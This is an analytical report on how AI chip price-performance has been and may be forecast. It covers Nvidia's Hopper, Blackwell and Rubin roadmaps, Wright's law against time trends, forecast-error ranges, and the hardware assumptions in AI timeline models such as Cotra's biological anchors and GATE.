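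Mixing precisions affects a forecast more than the choice of years does. Over five years, growth of 138% a year gives a factor of 76, while 73% gives a factor of 15. To sustain the higher rate, Nvidia would have to keep moving to shorter number formats, and a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before reaching one bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own lower rates will last, despite the speeds Nvidia has announced for coming years, because shorter formats and extra dies may soon bring diminishing returns.

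### Why a speed roadmap does not forecast price-performance

Nvidia usually publishes no official launch price for its top data-centre chips. Large customers negotiate their own deals, often for whole systems. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations because they could not find good prices. Huang gave CNBC the $30,000–40,000 range for Blackwell in March 2024, but the top of that range is a third higher than the bottom, enough to cancel the whole gain per square millimetre between Hopper and Blackwell.

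A new chip's speed can rise much more than its speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's performance at 3.54 times that of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, and its performance per dollar at 2.57 times, which implies that the price rose by 38%. They used the measure from US export controls, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. Under this measure, a format with half as many bits scores higher only if it more than doubles the speed, as the B300's 4-bit format does. At 8 bits, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200 and does about 1.65 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The B300's price is estimated from the price of an eight-chip server board, so the price increase and the gains per dollar are rough.

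Across all the data-centre GPUs, 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, but launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41%. At those rates, speed would grow 127-fold over ten years and speed per dollar 31-fold. A forecaster who mistook the first for the second would overestimate the growth in speed per dollar by a factor of about four.

Prices also change after launch. In August 2026 Nvidia warned that memory prices were rising faster than expected. According to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量*, Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to 71–72% around the end of the year and then recover, partly through price increases, to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. If Nvidia charges 10% more for an unchanged chip, price-performance falls by 9%, even if the chip meets the roadmap's dates and speeds.

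### Rubin and its successors in late 2026

Rubin has arrived on time and in volume. Nvidia announced on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, had shipped. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October, as Nvidia had forecast in August (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or more than 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

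Nvidia also kept to its promised speed. The figure it gave in March 2025 came to 50,000 TFLOP/s per GPU at 4 bits, and it repeated that figure at the launch in January 2026. Peak speed follows directly from a chip's design, so a vendor can predict it far better for a nearly finished chip than Intel could for 10 GHz processors five to ten years ahead. But the 50,000 figure is for running trained models. For training, Nvidia gives 35,000 TFLOP/s, which is 3.5 times the B200's rate without sparsity, from a chip with 1.6 times as many transistors. Buck's claim that Vera Rubin generates ten times as much AI output for the same power covers whole systems and depends on the model and settings chosen, so it is an even weaker guide to the hardware.

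Rubin Ultra is in more doubt. Nvidia's March 2025 plan put four large dies in each package and 144 packages in a new rack called Kyber, for a total of 576 dies. In June 2026 Nvidia dropped the four-die version because of packaging problems, according to Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging*. With two dies per package, the same rack would hold half the silicon. Three months after Huang had shown Kyber on stage, SemiAnalysis reported that the rack had slipped by more than a year to 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to trouble with the large circuit board inside the rack.

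Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, although Huang did not address the Kyber report when he promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, repeated in November that the roadmap was on track. She and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because Nvidia could still release a product called Rubin Ultra in 2027, but make it smaller and sell it in the existing rack. The fair test will be whether Nvidia delivers the four-die chip and 144-package rack it described in 2025. Both reported setbacks involve new ways of assembling hardware, which carry much the same risk as a new manufacturing process. Feynman, due in 2028, is too far off to assess.

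## Does cost fall with time or with cumulative production?

Vendor roadmaps cover only a few years, so anyone forecasting prices for the 2030s has to extend a past trend. Forecasters can assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year or every time cumulative production doubles. For most technologies, the two assumptions have given almost the same forecasts, because production has grown at a fairly steady rate. They give different forecasts for AI chips, whose production began growing much faster in 2023.

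### The two rules

Generalised Moore's law extends Moore's idea from transistor counts to the cost of any technology:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, m the rate of decline and B the cost at the start. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing by Theodore Wright. It replaces time with x, the total number of units ever made:

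cost = B × x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32, for example, cost falls by 20% per doubling, about what Wright found for aircraft.

Under generalised Moore's law, a product gets cheaper at the same pace whether manufacturers build a thousand units or a million. People usually explain Wright's law as learning by doing, meaning that manufacturers improve their methods with practice. If that is right, a government or a large customer can make a product cheaper by ordering more of it.

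The two rules are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A) / g, and putting that into generalised Moore's law gives

cost = B × e^(−(m/g) × ln(x/A)) = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of w = m/g. A technology whose cost depends only on time will therefore fit Wright's law perfectly, and one whose cost depends only on cumulative production will also show a steady exponential decline over time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) checked this relationship on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* and found that the measured exponents were close to m/g.

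Annual production can be erratic, but cumulative production is much smoother because it includes every earlier year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports this difference for DRAM, the working memory in computers. The yearly growth rate of DRAM production had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.13 for cumulative production.

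### Which rule has forecast better

Nagy and colleagues compared the rules by hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Their data covered 10 to 39 years of costs and production for chemicals, energy technologies, computer hardware and a few other products, including beer. Besides the two main rules, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on annual production and two combined rules. They dropped the rule that combined time with cumulative production because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting.

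The other five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law narrowly did best. According to the fitted error curves, a typical forecast ten years ahead was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, whichever rule produced it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The time trend did slightly worse than Wright's law at long horizons, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

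Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using a method that forecasts changes from the latest known cost. Wright's law was again slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. The test also favored Wright's law by using the true production figures for future years. A real forecaster has to predict production too, which adds another source of error. For a steadily growing industry, a time trend is simpler and about as accurate.

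Neither rule fits computer hardware better than the other. The table gives figures from the same study. The last two columns show the standard deviation of yearly cost changes around each rule's prediction, on a logarithmic scale.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in production | Exponent w | Variation around time trend | Variation around Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
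| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DRAM | 36% | 87% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 45% | 80% | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, fits transistors slightly better than a time trend does. The time trend fits hard disks better, and the two fit DRAM about equally well. All three technologies got cheaper far faster than the chemicals in the data, most of which fell in cost by 2–12% a year, but their costs were also more erratic.

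### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a time trend is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks do not fade, so a year of unusually slow progress shifts the whole future path. The forecaster takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it from the latest cost. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

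K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the technology's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. The term τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate of progress, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The factor in front allows for having to estimate the volatility too. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 30 with a five-year record and 15.6 with an 18-year record. Even an endless record could not bring it below 10.

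Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies at horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. To allow for this, they let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which replaces τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

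A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. With an 18-year record and a ten-year horizon, this raises the expression from 15.6 to 27.9.

### A range for computing costs in ten years

The formula can give a range for forecasts of the price of computing. The central forecast assumes that speed per dollar keeps growing by 41% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The table below uses the transistor's volatility of 0.24, the lowest of the three hardware figures. The standard error of the ten-year forecast is therefore 0.24 × √27.9 = 1.27 on a logarithmic scale. An 80% range extends 1.33 standard errors to each side (from Student's t distribution with 17 degrees of freedom), which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by 5.4.

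| Years ahead | Central gain in FLOP/s per dollar | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.0–2.0× |
| 5 | 5.6× | 1.9–16× |
| 10 | 31× | 6–170× |
| 20 | 960× | 60–16,000× |

The ten-year range corresponds to doubling times from about four years down to 1.4. It would widen to 2–450 with DRAM's volatility and narrow to 9–110 with θ set to zero, although Farmer and Lafond's tests strongly reject that value. GPU prices may also be steadier than transistor prices were, which would make the range too wide. Progress in the hindcasts tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, so the upper half of the 20-year range probably deserves less weight than the lower half.

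### When production speeds up

The rules give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. Suppose production of some chip has long grown by 40% a year while its cost has fallen by 24% a year. The exponent is then

w = −ln(0.76) / ln(1.40) = 0.274 / 0.336 = 0.82

which is close to the transistor's 0.85. Now suppose that production starts growing by 150% a year. Once cumulative production grows at that rate too, Wright's law multiplies the cost by 2.5^(−0.82) = 0.47 each year, a fall of 53%. The time trend still predicts 24%. After three years at these rates, a dollar buys 9.4 times as much under Wright's law and 2.3 times as much under the time trend.

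The change takes a few years to have its full effect because cumulative production still includes the units from the slower years. In the first year of faster growth, the cumulative total rises by only 71%, and Wright's law predicts a 36% fall in cost. The predicted annual fall increases to 44%, 49% and 51% in the next three years.

Sales of AI chips have accelerated in a similar way. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is the 150% growth rate in the example. Epoch AI also found that the total stock of computing power has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

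If AI chips followed Wright's law with an exponent of 0.82, cumulative production growing 3.3-fold a year would have cut the price of computing by 62% a year. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which means the price fell by 33% a year. Over three years, Wright's law would have predicted a 19-fold gain in performance per dollar, 2.5 doublings more than the estimated 3.3-fold gain. A time trend with prices falling 24% a year would have predicted a 2.3-fold gain, about half a doubling too little.

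A fairer comparison uses an exponent calculated for GPUs. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. Combined with the 41% yearly gain in speed per dollar, that gives an exponent of ln(1.41) / ln(2.3) = 0.41. With this exponent, Wright's law would have predicted a gain of 64% a year during the boom, while the time trend would have predicted 41%. The actual gain was 49%, closer to the time trend.

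This result is weak evidence for either rule. The growth figure of 2.3 already includes the first part of the boom, and the 41% comes from a different set of chips and years, so the gap between 41% and 49% could be an artefact. The sales figures are also estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other vendors, which may make total production appear to grow faster than it did. But errors of this size could hardly hide the 62% yearly fall in price that a transistor-like exponent implies.

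The next few years offer another test, because growth has slowed since 2023. An exponent fitted to the boom is ln(1.49) / ln(3.3) = 0.33. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the cumulative total will slow towards the same rate, and Wright's law predicts that yearly gains in price-performance will shrink from 49% to 36%. Over five years, price-performance would improve 4.6-fold, compared with 7.3-fold if the time trend continues. That difference is well within the ordinary error of a five-year forecast, so this test may not show which explanation is right either.

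### Prices, units and demand

Wright's law describes what a product costs to make, but Epoch AI tracks what the customer pays. Nvidia's large margins let the two diverge, since a vendor with more orders than it can fill has little reason to pass on its savings. Production costs could therefore have followed Wright's law since 2023 even though prices did not. For Google's chips, Epoch AI has counted what Google pays its suppliers. Now that Google sells to outside customers, Epoch AI plans to include the prices they pay, which could raise the recorded price without any change in the hardware. The hindcasting studies have a similar weakness, since they often used prices where costs were unavailable.

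The choice of unit matters just as much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster. An exponent measured in FLOP/s counts such an improvement twice, as a lower price per unit and as a larger number of units. If a company sells the same number of chips every year at the same price but doubles their speed each year, the price per FLOP/s halves annually and cumulative FLOP/s soon doubles annually, so the exponent is 1. Yet the company makes no more chips each year, and a larger order might not make them any cheaper.

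If the learning happens in chip factories, wafers may be the best unit for measuring cumulative production. By that measure the AI boom has been modest, since the logic dies in AI chips used less than one large plant's output in 2025. Wright's law applied to wafers would therefore not have predicted much acceleration. FLOP/s may also be too narrow a measure of what customers get. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6 times.

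Causation can also run from price to production. If customers have a fixed budget, they buy twice as many units when the price halves. The data then show an exponent of exactly 1, even if production has no effect on cost. This may largely explain the high exponents for older hardware, since most of the growth in units sold came from lower prices. The figures for transistors imply that spending on them grew by only about 9% a year while the number sold grew by 79%. Spending on DRAM grew by about 20% a year, and spending on hard disks hardly grew.

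Spending on AI chips has grown too fast for falling prices alone to explain. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. If a surge in production lowers prices strongly, the effect should therefore be easier to see here than in the older data. The modest acceleration since 2023 suggests that much of the transistor's exponent came from lower prices raising demand, although rising margins could be hiding some of production's effect on prices.

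### Evidence from wartime production

A better test of causation needs demand that does not depend on price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of cost. Production also rose quickly and then fell, so cumulative production was less closely correlated with time than usual.

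Monthly output of one of Ford's armoured cars peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is evidence against the view that savings come only from a high rate of output. It is consistent with either continued learning or a steady trend over time, and distinguishing between them requires data on many products with different production histories.

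Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three sets of data and estimated the effects of time and cumulative production together.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of over 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by type of equipment | 7% | 54% |

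They concluded that time and production experience each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. The labour result is the most solid. The contract-price result is fragile, because the effect of experience lost statistical significance when they added a time trend and disappeared when they gave each type of equipment its own trend. They also had no monthly data on research spending, so that spending may explain part of what they attributed to time and experience.

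If the 24% yearly fall in the earlier example were split evenly between the two rules, half of it would continue regardless of production. The other half would increase with production growth, with an exponent of 0.41 instead of 0.82. If production growth jumped to 150% a year, the predicted fall in cost would be 40% a year, compared with 53% under Wright's law and 24% under the time trend.

However, wartime factories may not be a good guide to chips. They mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, which gave workers many chances to improve at the same task. Nvidia replaces its designs every year or two, and much of the gain in FLOP/s per dollar comes from the new design. A larger market can fund more design work, so higher production may still lower prices, but through research budgets more than through factory practice.

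## What hardware progress do AI timeline models assume?

Three of the best-known compute-based models of AI timelines assume that FLOP per dollar initially doubles every two and a half to three years. They differ more in their assumptions about what drives that growth and where it ends.

Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec used an earlier and simpler method. They estimated how much computation the human brain performs and forecast human-level AI for the time when hardware that powerful would become affordable. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, cites Moravec as one of its inspirations. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, describes a later series built largely on Moravec's price data. In that series, the computation a dollar buys has grown tenfold roughly every five years since 1940, a doubling time of about 1.6 years.

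Hardware is already cheap by the brain-equivalent test. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s and notes that an Nvidia A100, which delivers about 10^14, rents for $1 an hour, so a brain's worth of computation costs about $10 an hour. But being able to run a human-level AI cheaply is of little use until someone can afford to train one, so newer timeline models estimate the cost of training instead.

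### The shared calculation

In these models, a transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

computation required / algorithmic efficiency ≤ spending × FLOP per dollar

The computation required is the amount that training would take with the algorithms of a fixed base year, such as 2020. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in that year and rises as researchers find ways to train equally good systems with less computation. Moving algorithmic efficiency to the right-hand side gives effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

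Cotra's biological anchors model estimates the required computation from comparisons with the brain. In Epoch AI's summary, the central estimates from the six comparisons range from about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation a brain does while growing up, to 10^41 FLOP, based on the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Three estimates in between receive 65% of the model's weight. They assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and differ in how much experience it needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. Their central values are 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP.

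The right-hand side is easier to follow with numbers. Cotra put spending on the largest training run at $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. Over those 15 years, FLOP per dollar doubles six times, a 64-fold gain. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency also doubles every 2.5 years, which is within the range she considered. The largest run then grows from 4 × 10^26 effective FLOP to

4 × 10^26 × 100 × 64 × 64 = 1.6 × 10^32

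This is just enough for the lowest of the three neural-network estimates. Hardware provides about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and spending and algorithms provide the rest.

### Cotra's three hardware numbers

The model starts hardware price-performance at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubles it every 2.5 years, and caps it at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. It uses a single value for each of these three parameters but a wide distribution for the computation required.

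The starting level was based on the price of renting an Nvidia V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training would use a third of the chip's peak speed. At a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, this gives 125 × 10^12 × 3,600 / 3 = 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Doubling every 2.5 years would raise that to 6 × 10^17 after five years, slightly above Cotra's original figure for 2025, which she raised almost tenfold in 2022.

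The halving time was a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster, older one. Hadshar collects Cotra's reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Price-performance had grown slowly from 2008 to 2018, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of technology, so she did not want to extend a slow decade over most of a century. A technical adviser also told her that the newly released A100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of about 3.5 years.

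Cotra supported the long-run rate by listing improvements that she could foresee over about 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out the factors:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Purchase price spread over a longer useful life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 |
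| **All together** | **144** |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is 7.2 doublings, or one every 2.8 years. The model's doubling time of 2.5 years would give eight doublings, or a 256-fold gain, so the listed gains fall a little short of the rate they are meant to support.

The factor of 6 for chip design combines a factor of 2 for moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers with a factor of 3 for cheaper data movement. Cotra reported that data movement made up 70–80% of a GPU's cost and expected designers to bring its cost closer to that of arithmetic. Making the two equal would cut the total cost by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5, so a factor of 3 requires data movement to become cheaper than arithmetic.

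The next two factors depend on chips improving more slowly. If a design stays competitive for longer, its maker can recover the research cost from more sales, and its buyer can use it for more years. *Transformative AI and Compute* concludes that hardware will first get better and then get cheaper. In the forecast, these factors partly offset a slowdown in chip technology, but buyers benefit from the research saving only if competition forces vendors to pass it on. Nvidia's margin of about 82% on the B200 shows that vendors may not have to.

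Even if every improvement on the list were achieved, price-performance would rise from 1.5 × 10^17 to only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. The forecast's ceiling is nearly 50,000 times higher than that. Cotra expected unknown improvements to silicon, or a switch to something like optical or reversible computing, to carry price-performance past the plateau. She considered the forecast most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that. Her caution was sensible, because the forecast after 2040 depends mostly on improvements nobody had identified.

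### "Knowably mistaken"

Cotra considered the hardware forecast the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her quantitative estimates (quoted in Hadshar). She meant that other inputs were more uncertain, but better information on this one already existed. She knew that the chip industry published detailed technical forecasts, but she had read none of them and had interviewed no hardware experts.

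Using the roadmaps would probably not have changed her factor for transistors. The 2020 IRDS set a target of cutting the cost of a chip by 15% per node. If the industry introduced eight nodes in 20 years, costs would fall by a factor of 1 / 0.85^8 = 3.7, close to her factor of 3. The larger uncertainties were in chip design, number formats and vendors' margins, which the roadmaps did not forecast in terms of price per FLOP.

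An alternative set of inputs comes from a later forecasting tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in 2022 for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s in 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) answered. Hadshar converts their median answers into 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024 and a halving time of 4.1 years (range 2.6 to 7.5). The question covered ordinary retail prices, so it left out the machine-learning improvements on Cotra's list. One team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data, and many had used an outdated Wikipedia table. The slower rate is therefore weak evidence against Cotra's.

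### Research effort as the driver

In Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, FLOP per dollar rises with cumulative spending on hardware research rather than at a rate fixed in advance. Davidson fitted this relationship to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.

Cumulative research spending had recently grown by about 5% a year, which implies that FLOP per dollar grows by 25% a year and doubles in a little under three years. Davidson expects investors to "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, after which annual research spending grows by 17% a year. Hardware progress speeds up gradually because most of the cumulative total is still earlier spending, and the total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10%.

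Faster spending still has a large effect. After ten years of it, the cumulative total is 2.3 times its starting value, and raising 2.3 to the fifth power gives a gain of roughly 65-fold in FLOP per dollar. The gain would be about 12-fold without the extra spending and 16-fold with Cotra's halving time. The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over some of the research and speeds up progress further.

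The factor of five could come out the same even if time alone drove the progress, so it may not hold once research spending accelerates. An experience curve fitted to steady growth has the same weakness.

GATE also makes hardware progress depend on research spending, but much less strongly. Its equation for the growth rate of hardware efficiency H is

growth of H = 0.192 × H^(−0.0769) × R^0.14 × (room left below the ceiling)

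R is annual research spending in dollars, initially $100 billion. The negative exponent on H makes progress harder as the easy improvements run out. The last term starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. At the start, the equation gives continuous growth of 27.5% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's rate. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate only to about 30%. In the long run, ignoring the ceiling, each doubling of spending brings 0.14 / 0.0769 = 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency, compared with Davidson's five.

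*GATE* also distinguishes the price of new chips from the efficiency of all the chips in use. Better algorithms help every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new purchases, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Buying quickly also costs extra. With the default settings, adding chips at a rate of 100% of the existing stock per year makes computation cost ten times its normal price. This penalty looks far too severe, because the real stock of AI computing power has more than tripled each year since 2022 while computation has kept getting cheaper.

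### A trend with sampled gains

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates how much computation is needed for a system whose scientific writing a human judge could not easily distinguish from an expert's. It bases the estimate on how a language model's errors shrink with scale.

The model's hardware forecast combines a projection of GPU speed with a separate gain from specialised chip designs. Each simulation draws a growth rate for that gain from a distribution based on a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, with a median of about 26% a year and an 80% range of roughly 10% to 78%. Epoch AI capped the total gain at 250-fold, partly because Google's first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its time that lacked features for AI.

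Speed becomes FLOP per dollar through a rule for how long a chip lasts:

lifetime in years = 1.2 / (0.1 + yearly growth in speed)

When chip speed grows by 30% a year, buyers replace a chip after three years. If progress stopped, they would keep it for 12 years, and each dollar would buy four times as much computation. Cotra's factor for a longer useful life follows the same idea but is half as large. At $5,000 per GPU, the rule gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023.

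Anyone reusing the model should follow Epoch AI's written description rather than its printed equations. The equations take the larger of the specialisation gain and its cap, when they should take the smaller, as in the description. They also divide by the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's, such as 1.3, when the correct divisor under the lifetime rule is the growth rate, which would be 0.3 in that case.

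### The inputs side by side

GATE measures hardware in FLOP per year per dollar of purchase price, so its figures need converting to total FLOP per dollar. Its starting value is 10^18, based on an Nvidia H100 that costs $30,000–40,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip that runs for three years at a third of its peak speed does as much computation as one year at peak, so the starting value converts to about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The ceiling of 10^23 per year assumes a ten-year life, which makes it 10^24 FLOP per dollar.

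| Source of inputs | Starting level (FLOP per dollar) | Initial doubling time | Ceiling | Basis for the rate | Point or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP per dollar | Judgement between two past trends | Point |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 4.1 years | None forecast | Median price forecasts for 2024 and 2050 | Median with a range |
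| Davidson, 2023 | 3.6 × 10^17 at the quoted A100 rent | About 3 years, then shorter | Set by energy use | Research spending, fitted to past data | Best guess and a distribution |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | 4 × 10^17 in 2023 | GPU trend plus about 26% a year | 250-fold for specialisation | GPU projection and staff poll | Specialisation gain is a distribution |
| GATE, 2025 | 10^18 in 2025 | 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP per dollar | Research spending, set to match recent growth | Default with a range |

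The starting levels are within a factor of three of one another, even though they refer to different years and chips. The models differ more in whether the doubling time shortens, as in Davidson's model, or lengthens, as in GATE when research spending stays flat. Hardware is only one part of effective compute. According to a 2025 review by John Crox, described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute.

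Some forecasts do not use FLOP per dollar as their main hardware input. The AI Futures Project's 2025 compute forecast, written for its AI 2027 scenario, projects the stock of AI chips from how many chips factories will make and how fast each chip will be.

### What sets the ceiling

Cotra and GATE both cap hardware price-performance at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, but for different reasons. Cotra allowed for about six more orders of magnitude of progress by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. This was a judgement based on past progress rather than on a physical limit.

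*GATE* calculates its ceiling on price-performance from the cost of electricity, which remains however cheap chips become. Davidson proposed this method. The calculation starts with an estimate that CMOS chips could eventually perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. It then assumes that electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which *GATE* rounds down to 10^24.

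GATE's starting level and ceiling use different precisions. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is a 16-bit figure. If energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as the calculation assumes, the 16-bit limit is 16 times lower, at about 10^23 FLOP per dollar. GATE's default therefore allows a 100,000-fold improvement, while a consistent 16-bit comparison allows about 10,000-fold. Cotra's ceiling has a similar problem. At the 8-bit precision she expected, the energy limit is about 4.5 × 10^23, less than half her ceiling, so silicon could not reach that ceiling even with very cheap electricity.

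Current chips are far from these limits. Nvidia's B200 performs about 1.9 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, roughly 160 times below the estimated maximum. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, ten times what a dollar of the chip's price buys over four years at peak speed. The purchase price is therefore the main cost today, and it would have to fall about 14,000-fold per FLOP to reach the 16-bit limit. GATE acknowledges that other obstacles could stop progress before energy does, and it allows the ceiling to be 100 times higher or lower.

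The model separately limits the world's total computation, because the electricity used for computing turns into heat. The limit is 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year, the amount that near-perfect CMOS chips could perform using 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth.

A ceiling slows progress long before hardware reaches it, but its height matters little at first. If research spending in GATE stayed constant, the doubling time would lengthen from 2.5 years to 3.8 years after a tenfold improvement in hardware, or to 4.0 years if the ceiling were ten times lower. After a hundredfold improvement, it would be 6.0 years with the original ceiling and 7.2 years with the lower one.

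## How did the GPU price assumptions of 2020 fare against Hopper and Blackwell?

Cotra's biological anchors model assumed in 2020 that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. The 2025 figure was about right for renting one of Nvidia's Hopper chips, released in 2022, but more than four times too low for buying one of its Blackwell chips, released in 2024. The assumed growth rate has held up fairly well.

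### Buying and renting

To turn a chip's price into total FLOP per dollar, a forecaster has to assume how long the chip lasts and how much of its speed training will use. With a three-year life and one-third utilisation, a chip does as much work as it would in one year at peak speed. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so

FLOP per dollar (bought) = peak FLOP/s × 3.16 × 10^7 / purchase price

A renter pays by the hour, and a third of an hour is 1,200 seconds, so

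FLOP per dollar (rented) = peak FLOP/s × 1,200 / hourly rent

| GPU | 16-bit TFLOP/s | Purchase price | Rent per hour | FLOP per dollar, bought | FLOP per dollar, rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | $11,500 | $1 | 3.4 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | | $1 | | 3.7 × 10^17 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | $34,000 | $2.50 | 9.2 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | $40,000 | | 1.8 × 10^18 | |

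The V100's price is calculated from Zheng and colleagues' figure of $92 per TFLOP/s. They also give the A100's speed and the B200's speed and price. The H100's price is Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. The V100's rental price comes from Cotra and the A100's from Davidson. The H100's rental price is only an example, since rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. An H100 would give 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at $2 an hour and 3.0 × 10^17 at $4.

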